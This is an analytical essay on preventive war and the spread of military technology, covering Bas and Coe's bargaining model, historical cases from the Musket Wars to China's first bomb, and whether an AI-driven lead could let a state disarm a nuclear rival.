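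A laggard with a 35 percent or lower chance of winning would do better to wait, however bleak its future, because war would bring it no more than 280. A laggard is therefore most likely to attack early, while it is close enough behind to have a real chance of winning.

This assumes that the leading state would use its advantage only to bargain. If the laggard expected to be conquered next year, waiting would be worth 100, and it would attack if its chance of success were above 12.5 percent. Bas and Coe likewise found that expecting a later war makes an early one more likely. They argue that Egypt had reason to attack Israel in 1967, when neither had a usable nuclear weapon but Israel was much closer to one.

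Nuclear weapons also greatly reduce the laggard's temptation to strike. Under Powell's rule, if war would destroy half of what is in dispute, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify an attack. But this holds only if the laggard does not expect to be attacked. A nuclear-armed laggard that expects the leading state to disarm it later has both motives for striking, fear of attack and fear of decline.

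Laggards can usually try to catch up, which is cheaper than attacking. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that decide in each period whether to build arms and whether to attack. Suppose an attacker needs at least 1.5 times as many arms as the defender to win. With 5 units against 4, the leading state cannot win yet, but it could if it built one more and the laggard did not respond. If building is cheap, the laggard almost always builds, and the leading state, expecting this, almost never does. With 6 against 3, one more unit would not save the laggard, so neither side builds and the leading state attacks. The laggard never attacks in this version of the model because it would be sure to lose.

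### The Musket Wars

Bas and Coe's clearest case of a leading state choosing war comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began to visit its northern coast, and the Maori tribes there acquired muskets, which they used to raid tribes further south that had none. Earlier fighting between tribes had been occasional and had often killed few people, but these wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

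All the conditions for preventive war were present. Muskets gave a huge advantage, and the tribes that had them could expect their rivals to get muskets soon, as more ships arrived. War was also easier for the attackers, who could kill from a distance and feed long expeditions with potatoes, another European import.

Bas and Coe only infer the preventive motive, however. Tribes that had old enemies and could defeat them easily might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their advantage forever. Evidence that they first attacked the tribes most likely to get muskets next would support the inference, but Bas and Coe offer none.

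### The American monopoly and its end

The United States had a similar advantage over the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. In a private note of June 1946, quoted by Bas and Coe, President Truman told himself to stock up on atomic bombs and "drop one on Stalin". He never ordered such a strike, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the military historian Gentile, preventive war was a common idea among American planners in these years, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

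One explanation for American restraint is that a strike would have had a high material cost, *cA* in the model. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that demobilisation cut the US Army from over eight million soldiers to under two million within nine months. The Soviet army could have retaliated devastatingly in Europe. American forces had too few bombs to cover the Soviet Union and knew too little about its nuclear programme to destroy only that.

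George Quester and Scott Silverstone, whose work Bas and Coe review, doubt that this is enough. After 1950 the United States rebuilt its forces in about two years, and it could have done so in 1946. They give more weight to moral objections. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials did not believe the American public would support it.

A third explanation, from Bas and Coe, is that American leaders thought they had more time. Intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953 and considered one in 1951 or 1952 unlikely. They had little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American one. Some analysts also believed that the United States controlled the supply of the necessary materials. Because λ appeared to be close to zero until 1951, American leaders saw no need to hurry to attack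 or even to prepare.

The Soviet Union tried hard to keep the Americans uncertain about its nuclear programme. It even delayed its first test until it had enough material for more bombs, because a successful test would reveal the programme while the country still had almost nothing to retaliate with.

Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show which explanation is right. A country would not have prepared for preventive war if it thought the losses would be too great or if it thought it could wait. The historian Michael Gordin, whose work they use, accepts that the late estimate discouraged an attack but considers the lack of military preparation more important.

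The years after 1949 provide a partial test, because the mistake about timing was now plain. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes how Truman ordered a re-examination of American aims in 1950 in light of the Soviet bomb. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured going to war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his speech. Secretary of State Dean Acheson might have wanted a much tougher policy once the country had the forces for it. But the military balance did not change until about the end of 1952, when the Truman administration was about to leave office. Talk of rolling back Soviet power continued for a while under President Eisenhower, but he cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 the government had settled on an essentially defensive strategy.

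If the belief that there was plenty of time had been the main restraint, the United States would probably have attacked once it had rearmed. It did not, which suggests that the expected toll of war or moral objections would have held it back in the 1940s too. This evidence is imperfect, because the expected toll had also changed. By the time the United States was ready to fight, the Soviet Union had around a hundred nuclear weapons. American leaders never felt prepared for war and safe from nuclear retaliation at the same time.

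Historians also disagree about how close the government came to preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg, whose 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* traced the debates of 1949 to 1954, has argued that the impulse towards it was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars realised. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, two of the reviewers thought he overstated its strength.

### Plans against China's bomb

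In the early 1960s the United States used spy planes and satellites to watch China's progress toward the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese test would be the worst event of the decade. The head of his arms control agency recalled him wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed this as talk, but the documents show that officials made plans.

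In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic and warned of retaliation, but expected better results with Soviet help. Kennedy had his envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". American officials also discussed a commando raid with Taiwan, and Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would simply shoot down the planes.

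In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air attacks. The plan required many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. The target country had no nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson are certain that the proposal was not pursued.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against an attack. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because American weapons could reach China, Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, and China's leaders would remain cautious. In Bas and Coe's terms, he expected *p11* to be almost as high as *p10*, which removes the reason for preventive war even if the rival is about to get the bomb. In 1964 he added that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, might miss some of the sites, and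 could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. At about this time, the director of central intelligence was telling allies to expect a test within sixty days. American restraint before 1949 may be explained by a belief that there was still time to wait, but that cannot explain the 1964 decision. The president had other reasons for caution, including an election in November and his wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. The documents do not show how much weight he gave to Robert Johnson's analysis.

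China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they wrongly believed that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. The analysts had thought the Lanzhou plant was behind schedule. Robert Johnson had thought that a Taiwanese sabotage team might be able to destroy the Baotou plant, but a successful raid there would have left China's source of uranium for the bomb intact.

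## When both sides get the technology at about the same time

When a technology spreads to both rivals at about the same time (synchronous diffusion), neither side gets ahead, which seems to remove the motive for a preventive strike. The argument that this is safe depends on rivals usually staying level and having no reason to fight when they are.

### Whether rivals stay level

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, distinguished races in quantity, where states build more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, where they replace those weapons with better ones. He compared a race in quantity to a marathon, which the richer or more determined state wins. A race in quality is more like a series of sprints, each from a new starting line, because a new weapon reduces the value of the leader's existing stock.

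Huntington's best example was the *Dreadnought*, the battleship with only heavy guns that Britain introduced in the 1900s. Britain had 63 battleships of the older kind and Germany had 26. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve of the new kind and Germany nine, so a lead of more than two to one had shrunk to four to three. Britain rebuilt a clear lead by 1912, but Huntington thought it would not have done so if Germany had brought out a still newer type in 1909. He concluded that rivals stay closer to equal in strength when weapons change faster.

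Huntington gave two reasons why rivals tend to get new weapons at about the same time. Separate laboratories working on the same problem are likely to solve it almost simultaneously. It also takes years to turn a design into a large force, and by then the rival has heard of it and begun its own programme. He therefore concluded that fear of a decisive breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience". He treated the American atomic monopoly as an exception because the United States had developed the bomb for an earlier war.

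The main nuclear technologies of the Cold War give his claim mixed support:

| Technology and milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | July 1945 | August 1949 | Soviet Union 4 years behind |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test of a thermonuclear device | November 1952 | August 1953 | Soviet Union 9 months behind |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), first successful long-range flight | November 1958 | August 1957 | United States 15 months behind |
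| Nuclear submarine with 16 ballistic missiles, entry into service | December 1959 | November 1967 | Soviet Union 8 years behind |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, first deployment | 1970 | 1975 | Soviet Union about 5 years behind |

When Huntington wrote, the Soviet lag behind the United States had fallen from four years to less than one, and the two countries were about even on long-range missiles. The lag then grew again, but the Soviet Union closed every gap. The record therefore gives more support to his view that a lead in quality is always lost than to his view that rivals innovate almost simultaneously.

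The lags also depend on which milestone is used. The Soviet device of 1953 had a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. For submarines, the choice of milestone even changes which country was ahead. A Soviet submarine launched a ballistic missile from the surface in 1955, years before any American submarine did so.

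Huntington also thought races in quality were less likely to end in war because they cost less, so governments had less need to stir up hatred of the enemy to justify ever greater sacrifices. As ironclads replaced wooden warships, for example, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867. The editor of a 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay, drawing on the judgments of Charles Fairbanks and others, classified the thirteen races it covered. All five that ended in war had been races in numbers, though one also involved new types of aircraft. But four of the five ended in the Second World War and the other in the First, so the pattern comes from only two wars, both fought before any rival had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

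### Why level rivals might not fight

Bas and Coe offer a proof of the second claim, that rivals with equal technology have no reason to fight. In their bargaining model, no war occurs once both sides have the technology. Suppose each side then has an even chance of winning a war over benefits worth 1 a year, and war would cost each side 0.1 a year. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least that much. If A was receiving 0.75 before B caught up, B will demand more, and A will give up just enough to keep B from fighting, which leaves A with 0.6. Neither side expects the balance to change again, so the new bargain lasts.

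The proof assumes that no further technology is coming. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let new technologies keep arriving, each of which shifts the balance at random. In their simulations, the more often new technologies arrive, the smaller the range of balances at which the two sides stay at peace. A state that is ahead knows its advantage will soon disappear, so it is more tempted to use it. Huntington expected the opposite, that rapid innovation would bring peace by making every lead short.

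The model also assumes that each side's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the war. It therefore shows that equal possession removes the motive for a preventive strike, but cannot show that equal possession removes the motive for a preemptive one.

### Expecting to come second

Even if states are safe once both have the technology, the period before that may be dangerous. Huntington himself thought war most likely just before superiority passed from one side to the other. Admiral Tirpitz, who built up the German navy after 1898, spoke of a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy his fleet before it was strong enough. The British government never seriously considered doing so, but loose talk in London caused repeated scares in Germany.

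Bas and Coe measure this danger with Δp, the change that A expects in its chance of winning a war by the next period, when neither side has the weapon yet:

Δp = *λA*(1 − *λB*)(*p10* − *p00*) + (1 − *λA*)*λB*(*p01* − *p00*) + *λAλB*(*p11* − *p00*)

Here *λA* and *λB* are the two sides' chances of getting the weapon by the next period. A's chance of winning is *p00* if neither side has it, *p10* if only A does, *p01* if only B does and *p11* if both do. The three terms cover the cases where only A gets the weapon, only B gets it and both get it.

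Suppose *p00* and *p11* are both 0.5, *p10* is 0.9 and *p01* is 0.1. If the two sides are equally likely to get the weapon, the first two terms cancel and Δp is zero. But if A's chance of getting it is 0.1 and B's is 0.3, Δp is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or −0.08, so A expects its chance of winning to fall by eight percentage points.

According to Proposition 5 of the paper, when the future favours B, A attacks if

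*p00* − *cA* − [δ/(1 − δ)] × Δp > 1 + δ*S*

As before, *cA* is A's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. *S* is how much more value A can expect from peace than from fighting after the balance shifts. It is small if a later war is likely.

With costs of 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.4 when the chances are equal. The right side is at least 1, so there is peace. With the unequal chances, the left side rises to 1.12, and the outcome depends on what B would do if it got the weapon first. B would attack if A then had more than about an 11 percent chance of catching up in the next period. In that case A would gain little by waiting, so *S* is only 0.06, the right side is about 1.05, and A attacks now, before anyone has the weapon. If A's chance were lower, B would not attack, *S* would be 0.6 and A would wait. The model assumes that copying a weapon is at least as easy as getting it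 first, so A's chance is at least 10 percent, and there is peace only if it is between 10 and about 11 percent.

Two sides with equal chances of developing a weapon may still get it at different times. If each has a 10 percent chance per period, there is an 18 percent chance that exactly one gets the weapon in the next period and a 1 percent chance that both do. So when the weapon first appears, only one side has it about 95 percent of the time. In one of Bas and Coe's examples with these chances, peace lasts until one side gets the weapon, and that side then attacks because the other would have a 20 percent chance of catching up in each later period.

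Getting the technology at about the same time can prevent an incentive to strike first if the second side catches up before the first can use its lead, as with the hydrogen bomb. The device the United States tested in 1952 weighed more than 70 tons and could not be dropped from an aircraft, so being nine months ahead gave the country no usable advantage.

Unequal rivals can go to war even if both will get the weapon at exactly the same time, because it would make them equal. Suppose A has the stronger army and would win 80 percent of the time, but both sides are certain to get nuclear weapons next year, which would make the odds even. In Bas and Coe's model, with the same costs and δ, fighting now is worth 7 to A. The most A can get from peace is everything this year and 0.6 a year after that, for a total of 6.4, so it attacks. This result depends on the model's assumption that the costs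 of war are fixed. If nuclear weapons made war ruinous for B too, B would have to demand less, and A could wait without being worse off.

Wars of this kind should be rare, because states seldom know which technology is coming next, and most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. Bas and Coe expect the danger to be greatest when a powerful weapon already exists elsewhere and both rivals have seen what it can do.

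### The Six-Day War as an example

Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes in 1967 and had watched other states acquire the bomb. Nuclear weapons would have offset Israel's smaller population and territory, and made Egypt's technological weakness matter less. But Israel was much closer to getting them, so Δp was strongly in Israel's favour, which gave Egypt a reason to attack.

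But Israel attacked first, so the example works only if Israel was reacting to an Egyptian threat to its nuclear programme. Bas and Coe rely on recent historical work to argue that it was. Shlomo Aronson argues that Israel saw Egypt's troop movements into Sinai as preparation for an attack to stop the programme. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union flew reconnaissance missions over Israel's nuclear sites and gave Egypt false information about Israeli war preparations. On this reading, Israel struck preemptively because Egypt had a motive for a preventive strike.

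Bas and Coe acknowledge that many of these claims are controversial and name historians who hold other views. Egypt had also expelled United Nations peacekeepers from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which could have led to war even if neither country had had a nuclear programme. The case shows how the mechanism might work, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism has ever caused a war.

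### Equal arsenals that reward the attacker

The other danger remains after both sides have the weapon. Some weapons give an advantage to whoever uses them first, so when both sides have them, each has a reason to strike before the other does.

In a simple example, two countries each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use its whole force to destroy 80 of the enemy's missiles, leaving it with none while the enemy still has 20. If both countries instead put three separately aimed warheads on each missile, an attacker can aim two at each silo using only 67 missiles. Each silo has a 20 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 4 percent chance of surviving two.

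| After the attack | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker has fired | 100 | 67 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 80 | 96 |
| What the victim has left | 20 missiles with 20 warheads | 4 missiles with 12 warheads |
| What the attacker has left | Nothing | 33 missiles with 99 warheads |

The two arsenals are equal in both columns, but the exchange rate differs. With single warheads, each missile fired destroys 0.8 of an enemy missile on average, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. With three warheads aimed at three different silos, each missile fired destroys an average of 2.4.

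This lowers the level of suspicion at which a frightened state would do better to strike. If harm is counted as the number of warheads the enemy has left, a country that strikes first faces 12 and a country that is struck first faces 99. Either would do better to strike if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above about 12 percent. By this measure, no level of suspicion would justify an attack if each missile carried a single warhead. The victim could also save its missiles by launching them as soon as it detected an attack, but then a false alarm could start the war.

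The example leaves out submarines. If each country kept 20 of its 100 missiles at sea where the enemy could not find them, about 23 would survive, carrying about 70 warheads.

Multiple warheads also reduced the United States' own security. The editor of the 1987 reprint observed that American land-based missiles became obsolete once the Soviet Union copied the technology. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but it never took effect. War on the Rocks' *The Second Coming of MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) reported a Stimson Center book's conclusion that India and Pakistan might follow China in deploying them. Pakistan announced a test of a multiple-warhead missile in 2017, and India tested one in 2024.

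### Numbers as insurance

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Huntington's. Using a mathematical model of a missile war, they found that a race in weapon quality can make crises less stable, but that the Soviet-American race in numbers in the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and provided insurance against better weapons.

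As Kugler and Zagare (1990) explain the model in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, each state has one level of expected damage above which it will not start a war and a lower level below which it will consider starting one. When both arsenals are small, neither side can deter the other. When both are large enough, each deters the other, and any further weapons provide a margin of safety against a technological breakthrough. Intriligator and Brito estimate that the superpowers reached mutual deterrence in about 1974.

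The missile example shows both the value of this insurance and its limits. If each country had 1,000 missiles instead of 100, each with three warheads, the same kind of attack would still destroy 96 percent of them, but the victim would have 120 warheads left rather than 12. If 100 warheads are enough to deter, only the larger arsenals are safe. But if better guidance raised each warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 80 to 95 percent, only seven or eight of the victim's warheads would survive. Each country would then need more than 13,000 missiles to have 100 warheads left after an attack.

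Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that Intriligator and Brito's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a state would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. Mayer built two sets of alternative models, and in most of them an arms race was unlikely to lead to a stable peace. Mutual cuts to moderate numbers of weapons would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. This weakens the case for large arsenals as the remedy, but it does not support Huntington's position either, because Mayer's doubts about arms races extend to the kind Huntington favoured.

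Kugler and Zagare reject the premise, shared by Huntington and by Intriligator and Brito, that equality between nuclear powers favours peace. In their view, war becomes possible when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state, because each then has a real chance of winning. They cite earlier research finding that about half of such transitions between major powers led to a major war. Those wars were fought without nuclear weapons, so Kugler and Zagare have to assume that leaders weigh the gains and losses of a nuclear war in much the same way.

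Huntington's claim that a lead in quality never lasts also looks less secure for some technologies than for others. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which might have greatly devalued Soviet nuclear forces and left the United States dominant if it had succeeded. Governments evidently thought such advantages worth pursuing. Between 1981 and 1987, American spending on military research and development doubled from $21 billion to $42 billion, while the defence budget as a whole grew by 38 percent. The United States was spending more on both quality and numbers, so the race in quality was not the cheap substitute for a race in numbers that Huntington had hoped for.

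The argument over quality and quantity depends partly on which quality is improving. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, suggests asking whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. By that standard, the American submarine force was a good investment because it remained useful after the Soviet Union copied it, while multiple warheads on vulnerable missiles were a poor one.

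### Acquiring an invention and using it

Two states may get the same invention in the same year and still differ greatly in what they can do with it. *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery, 2020) describes a chain of steps between an invention and a change in the military balance. A state first has to buy, beg, steal or copy the invention, then adopt it by fitting it into its existing weapons and forces. To gain the full benefit, it must also transform its forces by changing how they are organised and how they fight. A state can fail at any step because it lacks money, materials, skilled people or the willingness to reorganise.

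Even direct help may make little difference. The Soviet assistance that led China to use enriched uranium rather than plutonium in its first bomb may not have saved any time. Montgomery cites an analysis that found China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at about the same time. A copy of a rival's technology may also be out of date by the time it is ready, because the rival may have moved on.

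A country can fall behind a rival even when it has the money and skill to keep up. In the 1850s Britain had better supplies of coal and iron than France, yet the French launched the first ironclad warship in November 1859, over a year before the British. Huntington recounts that the British Admiralty kept building wooden warships through 1860, despite warnings that they were obsolete, and in 1861 asked for more money for timber than ever before. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven.

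Slow adoption may make diffusion safer, because a state that has just acquired a technology cannot immediately use it to attack. But it can also make two sides look equal when one has a real lead. If both have the same sensors but only one has trained its crews to find submarines with them, the balance is closer to Bas and Coe's *p10* than to their *p11*. Montgomery warns that technologies stored and sent in digital form are especially hard to keep from spreading, so rivals are more likely to acquire the same inventions together but differ in how well they can use them.

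## Whether a technological lead can disarm a nuclear power

A technological lead makes a nuclear first strike tempting only if it could remove the rival's ability to retaliate. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), the attacker would have to destroy the rival's silos, and find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, before the rival could launch on warning (fire while the attacking missiles are still in the air). Missile defences would then have to stop any missiles the rival still managed to launch, and the attacker's leaders would have to be willing to use nuclear weapons first. Cutting the links between the rival's leaders and their forces could help by delaying the order to retaliate.

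### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying any one of them. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.6 percent. Total success becomes likely only at much better odds, or against a much smaller arsenal:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
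|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 0.003 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent | 82 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent | 98 percent |

An attacker can improve its odds against a silo by aiming more warheads at it. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo, two have a 99 percent chance and three a 99.9 percent chance, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. Extra warheads do much less against a truck or submarine whose position the attacker has wrong, because they land in the same wrong place. To improve its odds against hidden weapons, the attacker needs better sensors or has to bombard the whole area where the weapons might be.

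An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of four submarines at sea has an 81 percent chance of destroying all four, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* with Nikita Lalwani, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

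Missile defences improve the attacker's odds further. If the strike leaves five of the 100 launchers on average and interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles those launchers fire, one missile gets through on average, and the chance that none does is 37 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the interceptors would have to stop 98 percent.

### Failures that all the launchers share

These figures assume that launchers survive or fail independently, but in a real arsenal they may all depend on orders sent through the same command system. If the attacker has an even chance of damaging that system so badly that no surviving launcher can fire, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6 percent to about 50 percent, even though it destroys no more launchers.

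A shared weakness can also change the odds of a successful strike. If all 100 launchers rely on one method of hiding, and there is a 95 percent chance that the attacker can defeat it, the strike destroys either all of them or none. The attacker still destroys 95 on average, but its chance of destroying all 100 is 95 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if each launcher's fate were independent. If the strike fails, the attacker faces 100 missiles rather than about five.

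A defender can guard against this by keeping several kinds of weapon, so that no single discovery would expose them all. The United States has missiles in silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. Command systems need variety for the same reason. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani. Some states also have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

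Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if an attack destroyed the national command. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate. Disabling the command system may therefore not prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, because even a short delay in retaliation would give the attacker more time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

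A single flaw can also undermine the attacker's whole strike. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If there is a 10 percent chance that a software fault or a new type of decoy defeats its tracking everywhere, the chance of total success falls to 81 percent. If the tracking does fail, nearly the whole arsenal survives.

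### The case that a lead can disarm

The best-known claim that one country had come close to this capability is in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006), which modeled a surprise American attack on Russia on a computer, using standard unclassified formulas. The model assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets and the fastest weapons to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. That result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

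Much of the result came from the state of Russia's nuclear forces and warning radars at the time. Its nine missile submarines together made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and were usually all in port. Its mobile missiles rarely left their bases. Its radars had a gap facing the Pacific, so its leaders might not have known of an attack from there until the warheads exploded. A Russia on alert, with submarines at sea and launchers dispersed, would have been a much harder target. Lieber and Press wrote that the attack would involve many uncertainties and that they were not predicting it would happen.

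China's arsenal was weaker still, with only 18 ICBMs able to reach the United States, all in fixed positions, unfueled and with their warheads in storage. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile, an attack would have only an 83 percent chance of destroying all 18. Lieber and Press expected the United States to keep a first-strike capability against China for a decade or more. In their 2023 paper, *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, they estimated that China had about 350 deliverable warheads and was on its way to 700.

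In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that the trend went beyond the weakness of two arsenals. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. More accurate missiles defeat hardening, better sensors defeat hiding, and arms reductions had left fewer weapons to destroy. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their work from Harvard's Belfer Center, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent by 2017.

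When each warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would have needed 25 warheads to get the chance of about 90 percent that a single warhead later gave it. This improvement makes an attack on 200 silos conceivable, though it would still take many warheads. Firing two at each silo, or 400 in all, would leave an average of two silos intact, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 percent. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82 percent. But accuracy doesn't help against missiles that have already left their silos.

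Greater accuracy could also weaken the moral objection to striking first. Pimpale argues that precise missiles could destroy silos with low-yield warheads that produce little fallout, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands instead of millions. The lower death toll depends on knowing exactly where each target is. To destroy a moving launcher, an attacker might have to strike a whole area, which would take larger or more numerous explosions.

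### Cheaper weapons through AI

Pimpale thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike have always been more financial than physical. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. The defender gains the advantage if AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors at the same time.

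His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this pays for intellectual work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the products.

These accounts support a large saving, but they do not by themselves support a tenfold one. If AI eliminated all spending on research, administration and sales, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. To reach a tenth, manufacturing and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too, because their prices include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although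 its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The companies would still have to pay for propellant, test sites and technicians' labour, however, and his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

The victim's costs matter too. Pimpale assumes they stay the same because the victim lacks comparable AI, but the victim may be able to answer each new satellite or interceptor with something much cheaper than a new missile.

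### Finding weapons that move

For example, if a country with 100 mobile launchers adds 400 convincing decoys, an attacker with 300 warheads, three for each real launcher, no longer has enough to put one on every target. Lalwani also mentions covering roads with netting, which hides movement from satellites and requires no advanced technology. AI may help the defender as well as the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and become a "fog of war machine".

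A mobile launcher can also move after the attacker finds it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker still has to pass the location to a weapon and fire it, and the weapon has to get there. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour after its last sighting could be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, if the terrain lets it go in any direction. If the attack takes ten minutes, the area falls to about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, which is why Winter-Levy includes faster trucks among the cheap countermeasures.

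Better sensors would still make some difference. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI could use this data to greatly reduce the area to be searched. States that rarely move their launchers, or have few roads to hide them on, would be most vulnerable.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and submarines can operate across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines have collided because neither detected the other. But according to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. Soviet boats were easier to follow because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and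 Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

As of 2026, no published source describes a system that can track every submarine of a major power. Pimpale relies on three technologies that might eventually do this together. Radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, but only in certain conditions. Laser sensors in orbit might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but they need clear weather. Both give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and has funded research on the drones.

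Horowitz doubts that drones can fill this gap soon. They have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, yet they have little room for batteries and cannot easily send messages from underwater. Finding even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrow waters, would require so many sensors that progress in AI alone would not be enough. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

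Public sources may understate how well navies can track submarines, since a navy that could track its rival's would want to keep that secret. But the rival could take precautions without knowing whether its submarines were being tracked. James Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy vessel could follow them.

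### Intercepting what survives

The United States is trying to build the defences that would form the last part of a disarming capability, although it presents them as protection. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, against attacks from any adversary. The first public details of how the Pentagon would build it came in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, the programme's head, said the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against smaller nuclear states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technologies such as directed energy.

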